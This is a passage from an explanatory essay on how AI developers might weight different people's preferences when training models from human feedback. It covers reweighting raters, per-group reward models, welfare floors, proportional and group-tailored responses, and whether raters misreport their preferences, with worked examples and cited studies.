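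Some people would go further and give previously excluded groups extra influence as compensation. An obvious objection is that the raters who gain influence today may not be the people who were excluded, and those who lose it may have done nothing wrong. A developer that still trains on old data can avoid this dispute by collecting extra data from an underrepresented group only until the group's share of all the data matches its share of the population. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but supplied only 2% of an existing set of 100,000 comparisons. If the developer collects 20,000 more and trains on all 120,000, the group has to supply 10,000 of the new comparisons, or half, to reach 10% overall.

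The correction also has a natural end, after which the group can supply its ordinary share, whereas a rule that raised a group's weight every time training went against its preferences could go on indefinitely.

### Preferences for harming others

Suppose 95 people each gain 0.1 units from a cruel joke about a small group, and the group's 5 members each lose 1.5. The total gain is 9.5 and the total loss is 7.5, so a sum with equal weights favours the joke. Harsanyi himself argued for excluding preferences that come from malice, envy or sadism in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams). He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which doesn't require helping them to hurt someone else.

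This changes $u_i$ but leaves $g_i$ the same. The 95 people keep their full weight on every other question and lose only the part of their gain that comes from someone else's suffering.

But a comparison doesn't show why a rater chose a response. Some of the 95 may have liked the wordplay, and whoever decides which preferences are malicious could use that power against a minority that wants harsh criticism of its government. Developers could ask raters whether they would still prefer the response if it hurt nobody. This would only partly help, because raters who wanted to hide their malice could say yes, just like those who enjoyed the wordplay. Developers may therefore find it safer to limit the harm a response can do to its targets than to judge raters' motives.

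### Stating the weights openly

Saez and Stantcheva's generalized welfare weights start from explicit views about fairness. A developer could likewise publish its weights, with a reason for each departure from equality and the evidence that would lead it to change that weight. For example, it might triple the weight of blind raters' data on questions about screen readers because blind people make up 2% of its raters but 6% of the people who ask those questions. Critics, who now have to guess at both the figures and the principle, could then dispute either.

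The comparison with taxation fails in one important respect, because in tax theory the person with the weight gets the money, while raters may be giving evidence about what would benefit someone else. Giving a pharmacist's feedback a high weight on a question about doses doesn't imply that society cares more about pharmacists, since the patients get the benefit. The schedule would therefore need two weights for each person, one for their feedback as evidence and one for their gains. Everyone's gains could count equally even if some people's feedback counted much more than others'.

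### Who is entitled to set the weights?

At present, the developer usually decides how much each person's preferences count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) leaves the developer out of its list of stakeholders because the developer ultimately decides what the system does. Many AI systems ignore what stakeholders want or give them no way to express it, which the paper compares to an extreme form of dictatorship.

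In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the ideal of counting the preferences of everyone the system will affect. Since asking them all is rarely possible, a developer could select a representative sample, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. The researchers expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted. Voting theorists normally require a rule to treat voters equally, so that swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result, but Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced raters should count for more.

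Steingrüber and Baum are more sceptical. They point out that collecting human feedback doesn't make a system democratic, because experts could supply the feedback as easily as the public. They think the most promising argument for public control is that a developer can coerce people by building its values into a model they depend on. An assistant that refuses to buy meat might coerce people if everyone had to shop through it. If people can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop themselves, it coerces them no more than a vegan supermarket does. Experts could therefore answer the argument by making sure people can choose between models with different values.

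Competition is a good answer for users who can switch models, but it does much less for other people. A job applicant can't choose which model the recruiter uses to summarise their CV, and the members of a group can't opt out of what a model writes about them. Newcomers also have no choice when a benefits office offers only one assistant. The case for giving people a say in the weights is strongest when they can't choose or avoid the model.

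There are also reasons to leave some decisions with the company. Coyne argues that the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, and that keeping it in charge makes clear who is responsible for any harm.

Even a public vote on the weights would need a rule for weighting the votes, and Steingrüber and Baum note that some of the people affected could reasonably reject any rule the organisers chose. Equal votes are the obvious default because the organisers would not have to decide in advance who has a good reason for extra weight. But if people voted only for their own interests, an equal vote in the medicines example would go four to one against those with a chronic illness, who have the most to lose.

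## How can chosen weights be built into training?

The easiest way to build chosen weights into training is to change how much each comparison counts, which requires only a record of who made each comparison. More demanding methods require estimates of what each group gains, or a model that can distinguish between its users.

### Reweighting the comparisons

A developer who knows which rater made each comparison can give rater $i$ a chosen data weight $w_i$ in the loss:

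$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the usual loss on rater $i$'s $j$th comparison, and $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that rater made. Dividing by $N_i$ stops prolific raters from counting more, so if every $w_i$ is 1, all raters count equally. To make the raters represent a population, the developer sets $w_i$ to the population share of the rater's group divided by the group's share of the raters. In the medicines example, people with a chronic illness made up 60% of the raters but 20% of the population, so each of them would get a weight of 1/3 and each healthy rater a weight of 2.

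Unequal weights make the result noisier, because it then depends heavily on fewer people. If raters' answers are independent and equally variable, a weighted panel is as noisy as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which statisticians call the effective sample size. The ten raters in the medicines example would be worth six. In a panel of 1,000 where one group supplies 20 raters, raising that group from 2% to 10% of the total weight reduces the effective sample size to 754. Raising it to 30% reduces it to 200. The developer can cap the largest weights to limit the noise, but the group then falls short of its intended share. No weight adds information about the group itself, whose views still come from the same 20 people.

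### A panel chosen by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to 1,394 raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so that a panel would roughly match American adults on each attribute separately.

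Many different panels can meet the same quotas. An algorithm set each panel's probability of being drawn in a lottery so that the rater least likely to be selected had the highest possible chance, then the second least likely, and so on. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. In the "hard" scheme, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. In the "soft" scheme, they kept everyone's comparisons and set each rater's weight to $\pi_i$, the chance that the lottery would select that rater. With panels of size $k$, the average of the hard loss over all possible draws equals the soft loss:

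$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The soft scheme should also be less noisy. The chances $\pi_i$ add up to 145 and none exceeds 1, so $\sum_i \pi_i^2$ is at most 145, and the effective sample size is at least $145^2/145 = 145$ raters.

They used direct preference optimization to train Llama models, from Meta, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For a test, they took 75 principles from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on rules for AI. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the models' answers, five times per question and in a random order each time. The order of the models was the same at all three sizes:

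| Rank | Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| 2 | PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| 3 | Everyone, with soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 4 | Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| 5 | None (the untrained starting model) | – | – |

At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of rankings. The soft model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%.

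The hard scheme did much better than the soft one, which is odd because they have the same loss on average. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's comparisons came up about ten times as often as they did in the full dataset. This repetition is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps and got the same order. But the hard result comes from a single draw of the lottery, and another panel might have done worse. The comparison between soft and unweighted training is a better guide to what reweighting achieves, and it shows a small effect. Even that comparison changes two things at once, because the unweighted model also gave prolific raters more influence.

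Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The panel matched Americans on age or religion, but Wightman and colleagues' European results suggest that large differences between countries remain after such matching. A panel like this could therefore miss a good deal of what Americans think.

Developers can also learn weights from data. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small, trusted set of target comparisons. They calculate how the finished reward model's error on this set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more, then raise the weights of comparisons that reduce the error and lower the others. Whoever chooses the target set is therefore also choosing the weights. They trained on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with target comparisons about science,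 mathematics and coding. The learned weights reduced the loss on new comparisons of the same kind as the target by 15%. A developer could instead use comparisons from a representative sample of the public as the target, although Driss and colleagues didn't try this.

### Why data weights are not enough

Data weights control how much each group's comparisons count as votes, but a vote counts barely more when the voter has more at stake. In the benefits-form example, newcomers gained 4 units from a plain response and professionals lost 1. Reproducing equal welfare weights required giving newcomers' comparisons 77% of the data weight.

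Now suppose the same people ask for a summary of a new rule. A short summary is worth 1 unit more than a detailed one to newcomers, and 4 units less to professionals, who need the details. With equal welfare weights, the detailed summary should score 1.5 units higher. But if newcomers keep 77% of the data weight, the short summary gets 57% of the weighted votes and wins. To get that 1.5-unit gap, the developer would have to give newcomers 23% of the data weight. No single data weight produces the right gap for both requests, even though the welfare weights are the same.

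Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this under their assumptions. If each rater has the same share of the data on every query, pooled training has the same effect on everyone as a weighted average of the models each rater would have produced alone. The logistic curve compresses strong preferences in each of those models, and averaging the models can't undo that. Changing the shares from query to query can reproduce any weighted sum of utilities, but to work out the shares the developer needs to know everyone's utilities, and could then just add them up directly.

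### A reward model for each group

To do so, the developer trains one reward model on each group's comparisons and combines their scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g(x,y)$$

To give everyone equal welfare weight, the developer sets $w_g$ to each group's share of the population. The gap is then $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ in the benefits-form example and −1.5 for the summary of the new rule, both as intended. To count newcomers' gains twice as much, the developer doubles their $w_g$ and changes nothing else.

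If the members of a group disagree with each other, the group's reward model still pools their preferences and has the same flaws on a smaller scale. Dividing people more finely reduces this problem but leaves fewer comparisons for each model. Training the language model directly, without reward models, doesn't help much either. Shirali and colleagues prove that when every type of rater has judged every pair of responses, a direct training loss that reliably finds the best average can use only the pairs on which all the types agree.

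Why add the scores, when a developer might care most about whichever group does worst? Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this alternative, max-min training, in 2024. It makes the lowest utility of any group as high as possible. The difficulty is that comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Adding 4 to all of the professionals' utilities would change none of their choices, but it can change who is worst off:

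| Newcomers' utility (plain, terse) | Professionals' utility (plain, terse) | Average favours | Max-min favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 2, 3 | Plain, by 1.5 | Plain (lowest utility 2, against 0) |
| 4, 0 | −2, −1 | Plain, by 1.5 | Terse (lowest utility −1, against −2) |

Both rows fit the same comparisons perfectly. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only an affine combination of utilities (a weighted sum plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the data. This rules out both the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities, and max-min training on the raw scores. The result doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues use equal weights and think any others need a strong justification.

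Max-min training makes sense again if the developer fixes a zero point, such as what each group got from the starting model. The aim is then to raise the smallest gain over that point, which may belong to a group that is already well off. Max-min training can also leave average utility lower than it could be. With the benefits form alone and a coin toss between the two responses as the zero point, any move towards plain responses hurts professionals and any move towards terse ones hurts newcomers. Max-min training therefore keeps the coin toss, although always giving the plain response would raise average utility by 0.75.

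### Learning the average from anonymous comparisons

Many datasets don't record who made each comparison. Without that information, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, but an algorithm can recover it if people disagree in a sufficiently regular way. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) identifies such a case.

If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, pooled training learns a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Decisive raters get low weights because their choices vary little. By this formula, a rater whose utility gaps are typically 4 units has only about 1.8 times the influence of one whose gaps are typically 1 unit.

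Their remedy is to change the loss. The usual one depends on how far apart the two scores are, and theirs depends only on which score is higher:

$$L_{\text{sign}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A reward model that minimises this loss scores the majority's choice higher in each pair, as far as possible. This is right if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure of any size is as common in one direction as in the other, because the majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. When two responses have the same average utility, symmetric departures cancel out and the vote splits evenly. If one response's average rises, its share of the vote rises above half.

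The benefits form example meets this condition because the average gain from a plain response is 1.5, with half the people 2.5 units above that and half 2.5 below. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because low-income students, 20% of the total, are 8.8 units above the average gain of 1.2, while everyone else is 2.2 below it. Most votes go against mentioning the grant, so the sign estimator would learn to leave it out, just as pooled training does. The method can therefore fail when a small group has a lot at stake.

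Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", each a language model given one real American's answers to a long survey. The twins judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, treated these functions as the twins' true preferences, and simulated choices from them. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the learned scores disagreed with the twins' average utility 8% of the time, compared with about 12% under pooled training. The method assumes that disagreements are symmetric, but the researchers had not made the twins' disagreements so, which means the method can work with some departure from that assumption.

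The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that used records of who made each choice to sort the twins into two, three or five groups. This is encouraging for developers who have only anonymous data, but the twins are language models playing survey respondents, and they may disagree less sharply than people do. Two randomly chosen twins differed by only about 10 percentage points, on average, in how likely they were to prefer a given response. The estimator also learns slowly. At its guaranteed rate, halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for ordinary statistical estimates.

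The method is designed to weight everyone's welfare equally. To use different weights, a developer would also have to reweight the comparisons, which requires knowing who made them. People's departures would then have to be symmetric in the reweighted population.

### Floors under what anyone can lose

A weighted sum can leave somebody badly off, whatever the weights are. A welfare floor sets a minimum directly. Let $U_n$ be how much person $n$ gains from the trained model compared with a coin toss between responses. The developer then solves

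$$\max \sum_n w_n U_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_n \ge b_n \;\text{ for everyone}$$

where $b_n$ is the person's floor. Because $U_n$ is a gain over a stated alternative, it depends only on differences in utility, which comparisons can reveal. This avoids the problem with max-min training on raw scores, although comparing one person's gain with another's still requires a common unit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor acts as additional welfare weight. Attach a price $\eta_n \ge 0$ to each floor (unrelated to the precision parameter that shares its letter) and add the priced constraints to the objective:

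$$\sum_n w_n U_n + \sum_n \eta_n (U_n - b_n) = \sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,U_n - \sum_n \eta_n b_n$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the best model that respects the floors maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which person $n$'s weight is $w_n + \eta_n$. In this setting everyone's gain is linear in the model's effects, and linear programming theory guarantees that suitable prices exist. The price $\eta_n$ is zero for anybody who would have been above their floor anyway. For everyone else, it measures how much the total weighted welfare falls for each unit by which that person's floor rises.

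Take the cruel joke that 95 people enjoy by 0.1 units each and that costs each of its 5 targets 1.5. An equally weighted sum favours telling it every time. Suppose the developer rules that no target may lose more than 0.15 units on average, compared with never telling the joke. The model can then tell it at most 10% of the time. The price that holds the model there makes the weighted gains and losses equal:

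$$95 \times 0.1 = 5 \times 1.5 \times (1+\eta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta \approx 0.27$$

The targets end up with 1.27 times as much weight as everyone else. A developer would have had trouble getting this result by choosing weights alone because, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model would always have told the joke at a weight of 1.2 and never at 1.3.

The developer weighted everybody equally and limited the harm, but someone who applied the inverse-optimum method to this model would recover the weight of 1.27 and might conclude that the developer cared more about the targets. The extra weight doesn't create the circles that Sher found in tax policy, because the floors and the sum both depend only on people's utilities.

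Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on their data from 2,387 raters of chatbot responses. They had estimated each rater's utility from at least 20 comparisons, using 15 features of the responses. Some people did worse without floors than they would have with a coin toss. The floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but average welfare fell further as the researchers raised the floor towards the coin-toss level. Nearly all of this loss came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with most other people's. Removing one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else.

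These results describe estimated utilities, and the researchers did not train a language model to respect the floors. The estimates are also noisy. The researchers split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to calculate how much each person's participation helped or hurt the others. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39. Some of the people whose protection seemed to hurt others most may just have had unusual errors in their data. Floors for groups would be less sensitive to such errors, but a group can be above its floor while some of its members are far below it.

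A strict floor also lets one person's small loss block a large gain for everyone else. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer rule, in which a person can lose something if the average person gains enough:

$$(1-\gamma)\times(\text{the person's loss}) \le \gamma \times (\text{the average gain})$$

At $\gamma = 0$ nobody can lose anything, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ nobody can lose more than the average person gains. The joke would fail this test because the average gain is 0.02 units and each target loses 1.5.

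### Sharing out the responses

A developer can train a model to vary its answers to a request, giving each group's favourite some of the time, instead of looking for the single best way to answer. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from a population split between two responses, with slightly more than half preferring one of them. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's favourite. Kim and colleagues want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first.

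Pairwise comparisons don't fully reveal how often an option is a rater's favourite. Suppose half the raters rank summaries long, medium, short and the other half rank them short, medium, long. Every pair of lengths splits the vote evenly, and medium is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them medium, long, short and the other half short, long, medium, every pair still splits evenly, but medium is the favourite of half the raters.

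Comparisons do give an upper limit. People whose favourite is response $i$ vote for it against every alternative, so their share of the population can't exceed $u_i$, the response's lowest vote share against any rival. Kim and colleagues set the probability of each response in proportion to this limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With two responses, this reproduces the population shares exactly. In the example with three summary lengths, every $u_i$ is one half, so the model gives each length a third of the time. Each group's favourite appears at least two thirds as often as it would if it matched the group's share of the population. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method that relies on pairwise vote shares can guarantee that this ratio exceeds $2/M$ for every population. With three responses, that limit is also two thirds.

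Recommendations that represent people's preferences proportionally win fewer votes. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but some people's favourite film was never recommended. The proportional method's recommendations won only 60% of the time, and each film's share of recommendations was at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings. Adjusting a single setting moves the method gradually from one result to the other. The researchers also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. The trade-off was clear on invented questions about favourite colours but much weaker on ordinary prompts, where another model's labels added noise.

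Drawing a rater at random for each query, with equal chances, gives exact proportionality. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that this method produced less total welfare than the highest achievable amount, by 16% in the kidney data, 26% in the chatbot data and 42% in the trolley problems.

The loss arises partly because the variation doesn't depend on who is asking. In the Pell Grant example, a proportional model would mention the grant to a random 20% of students. Most low-income students would never hear about it, and most students who did wouldn't need it. The average gain would be 0.24 units, compared with 1.2 from telling everyone and 2 from telling only the low-income students.

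### Different answers for different groups

A model given information about a user can tailor its answer to that person. The developer could train a separate model for each group if every user belonged to exactly one. But a user who is over 60 may also be an expert and a parent, and still gets only one answer. Ten such yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, and training separately for each could leave most of them with very little data.

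Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for overlapping groups. For each group, their algorithm keeps a mix of answers, which specifies how often to give each one. When a user arrives, the algorithm averages the mixes for the user's groups, giving more weight to mixes that have been doing well against the current policy. The user compares two answers, and the mixes for all the user's groups shift towards the winner. The final model averages all the policies from training.

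With enough comparisons, no group would strongly prefer a single fixed mix to what the model gives its members. Each group's distortion, as Gölz and colleagues call this worst-case ratio, therefore has the same upper limit that Nash learning achieves for a whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite that the model can give, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best any fixed mix could achieve. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

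They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The learner received only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well each group did. They repeated the test on six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which an AI model had rated while playing 16 characters.

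| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffees | Worst-group distortion, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.08 means that the worst-served group got about 93% of what its best fixed mix would have given it. With Nash learning, the figure was about 78%. For coffee, serving all four at random gave about 89%, so most of the advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding the harm that training for the whole population did to some groups. Choosing at random did much worse on the sky question because two of the six answers were wrong.

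Both studies were exploratory, and the researchers picked the coffee groups after looking at some of the data. The ratios also depend on treating the bottom of the rating scale as zero utility. Four coffees are a much narrower range of options than the responses a language model can write, so the experiments are better evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit in practice.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

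Giving users different responses removes the conflict if each response affects only the person who receives it and the model knows which one that person wants. Brodkey and colleagues describe a simple case with two responses and two equally common types of user, each of which gets 1 unit from its preferred response and nothing from the other. Any single policy yields an average of one half, while matching responses to users yields 1. For the benefits form, newcomers can likewise get the plain response and professionals the terse one, so the developer doesn't need to decide how much either group counts.

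The weights matter again as soon as the model is unsure who is asking. Suppose it thinks there is a chance $q$ that a student has a low income. Mentioning the Pell Grant gains 10 units if so and loses 1 if not, so with equal welfare weights it should mention the grant whenever

$$10q > 1 - q$$

which means whenever $q$ is above about 9%. If low-income students' gains counted double, the threshold would be just under 5%. A model that instead gave each student whatever most similar students prefer would leave the grant out until $q$ reached about 50%. Often the model can just ask. But some users won't want to reveal their income, and a student who has never heard of the grant may not see why the question matters.

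Other conflicts remain even if the model knows its users perfectly. A cruel joke can hurt its targets even if the model tells it only to people who enjoy it. A recruiter and a job applicant may want different summaries of the same CV, but the recruiter will read only one. A hospital that uses a model to order its waiting list has to put some patients ahead of others. Shirali and colleagues add that a developer may want one policy for everybody where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A person who would like to hear that a dangerous dose is safe should still get the same answer as everyone else.

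## How do raters respond when their answers affect the outcome?

Raters may change their answers when a developer gives some of them more weight, much as people report less income when a government raises the top tax rate. In the tax case, the size of the reaction determines how much redistribution costs. The methods described so far treat raters' answers as fixed, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 paper, treats data collection as mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who will respond to them.

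Raters can exaggerate how much they like one response or dislike another. They can supply more comparisons, which gives them more influence if every comparison counts equally. They can leave, which may make the remaining raters less representative. They can also falsely claim to belong to a group whose answers get extra weight. If a developer raised the weight of a group of 20 raters in a panel of 1,000 from 2% to 30% of the total, an outsider who falsely joined the group would have about 20 times as much influence as before, mostly at the expense of its real members.

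### Burying a strong rival

Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this voting rule can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose three raters compare every pair among four responses, and the developer uses the highest-scoring response. Two raters rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D.

Each response takes part in nine comparisons, three from each rater. If everyone is honest, A wins eight of them and B wins seven, so A gets the highest score. Now suppose the third rater dishonestly ranks A last. A wins only six comparisons and B still wins seven, so B, the third rater's favorite, gets the highest score. This rater compares A with B honestly and lies only when comparing A with C and D, which had no chance of winning.

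The other two can retaliate by ranking B last. C then wins six comparisons, as many as A, even though all three raters actually consider it third best. With thousands of raters, one person lying would rarely change the winner, but a coordinated group could.

### Rules that leave nothing to gain

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Designers want this partly because only honest answers show what people prefer. A strategyproof rule also prevents influence from shifting to people with the time and knowledge to work out how the rule operates. In the benefits-form example, those people would probably be the professionals.

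Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule works like a menu. The other raters' answers determine which outcomes are available to a person, and the rule picks the one that person reports liking best. Lying can't add outcomes to the menu, so it can't get the person an outcome they like better than the one they would get by answering honestly.

They prove that two kinds of rule qualify if everyone's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features:

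- **Voting by query.** Each query has two possible responses, and the rule counts only which one each person prefers. An extra vote for a response can never make it less likely. Majority voting is one example. A vote on one query has no effect on the others, so people do best by voting honestly on each.
- **Drawing a rater at random.** The rule follows the preferences of one rater, drawn with chances that the designer fixed in advance. A rater's answers matter only if the rule draws that rater, who then wants it to follow their real preferences. The developer doesn't need to hold an actual lottery, because a single trained model can reproduce its average effect on everyone, or come as close as the developer likes.

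Under the same assumptions, if raters always choose the response they prefer, pooled training approaches voting by query. If each rater's share of the data is also the same on every query, pooled training approaches a random draw.

Raters whose answers are noisy can exaggerate by always choosing the response they usually prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the professionals in the benefits-form example choose the terse response 73% of the time. If they chose it every time, the plain response's share would fall from 62.5% to 49%. The newcomers already choose the plain response 98% of the time, so always choosing it would raise its share only to 50%. Even then, the newcomers' implied weight would be 0.20, down from 0.30.

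Exaggeration helps people with mild preferences most, because people with strong preferences already answer almost consistently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under this kind of noise, the more a rater exaggerates, the more they always gain. Once everybody answers with complete consistency, nobody can gain by exaggerating further, but the comparisons no longer contain any information about how strongly people feel.

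### Why the two results differ

The raters in the A-to-D example answered without noise, yet one still gained by lying. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the developer uses the scores.

| | Borda result | Strategyproofness result |
|---|---|---|
| What the finished model chooses from | All the responses at once | The same pairs that raters compared |
| How it uses the scores | It gives the top-scoring response | It gives each response with the probability that the scores imply |
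| What scores are possible | Any score for each response | A weighted sum of the response's features |

When the model chooses from all four responses, making A look worse than C and D helps B. If the finished model instead faces only pairs, each equally often, its total effect on each person is the same as if it picked a random rater for each pair and followed that rater's answer. The third rater's lies then leave that rater worse off, because they have the same effect as giving C or D instead of A more often and don't help B against A.

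A chatbot is closer to the Borda case, since it can write any response and developers often train it hard towards the highest scores. The strategyproofness result better fits systems that choose between two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

### What honesty costs

These strategyproof rules don't account for how much people have at stake. Drawing a rater at random can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case, although it lost only 16% to 42% in the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined. The losses grew with disagreement. The average vote split 83 to 17 for kidney allocation (a 16% loss), 76 to 24 for food donations (31%), and about 70 to 30 for trolley problems (42%).

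These figures compare the random draw with the best policy for people's estimated utilities. A developer who asked people for their utilities and added them up might do much worse than that policy, because people could lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two features, which we can call warmth and brevity:

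| Response | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 0 |

One rater cares only about warmth and the other only about brevity. Honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 3/4, so A wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like warmth, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. The first rater gains 1/4, and the second loses 1/2. A similar lie can defeat max-min training.

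Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest rater brings average utility almost to zero. The rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the response this rater wants is chosen because it has a lot of that feature.

However, strategyproofness can also greatly reduce raters' welfare when there are many possible responses and no limits on what people can prefer. Allan Gibbard proved that a strategyproof voting rule must then be a random mixture of rules that each either follow a single voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Always giving the second choice yields an average of 0.99, while picking a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite yields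 about 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

### Taking the median

They also show that a developer can do much better by accepting a small incentive to lie, provided it can adjust each feature of the responses independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature, using only that rater's comparisons, and calculate a margin of error. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed choices most probable.)
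2. Take the median of the raters' values for each feature.
3. Calculate the lowest score each possible model could have within the margins of error, and choose the model for which this is highest.

Suppose five raters value brevity at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so either rule favours brief responses. If the first rater claims a value of −100, the average falls to −19, but the median is still 1.

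When the developer can set each feature independently, only the sign of each feature's median matters, because the best model has as much or as little of each feature as possible. If the sign already matches what a rater wants, the rater has no reason to lie. If it doesn't, a lie can only leave the median where it is or move it further in the wrong direction.

The method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the values that raters wanted to report. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most that rater $i$ can gain is, with high probability,

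$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models the developer could choose. Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

The guarantee for average utility has two parts. One is a loss of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ from using the median instead of the average. This loss shrinks as the number of raters $k$ grows. The other is an estimation error of order $k\sqrt{d/n}$, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best model. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this error from growing.

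The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, where most students would rather not hear about the grant. The median stays negative however many students the developer asks, so the method would leave the grant out. It is also hard to adjust features of text independently, since a response can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible. The theorem covers only linear rewards, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds to future work.

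### Do real raters behave strategically?

No published study appears to have measured how often paid raters misreport their preferences to steer a model. The closest behavioural evidence comes from people shaping their own recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player and randomly varied what each person was told about its algorithm. People told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it mainly used listening time. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations at the end.

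In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this kind of thing on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. But they were choosing what they themselves would see, while a rater has a tiny influence on a model that millions of people may use.

People also change their behaviour when they have nothing to gain from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. People who knew they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. They kept behaving this way in a later session that didn't train an AI.

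In a 2025 follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, the same researchers set up a game in which people could earn more by accepting unfair offers while training an AI. Participants tended to reject these offers, which suggests they acted more on intuitions about fairness than on calculations of their own gain. A strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying, but it wouldn't stop raters from changing their answers to teach a model how to behave.

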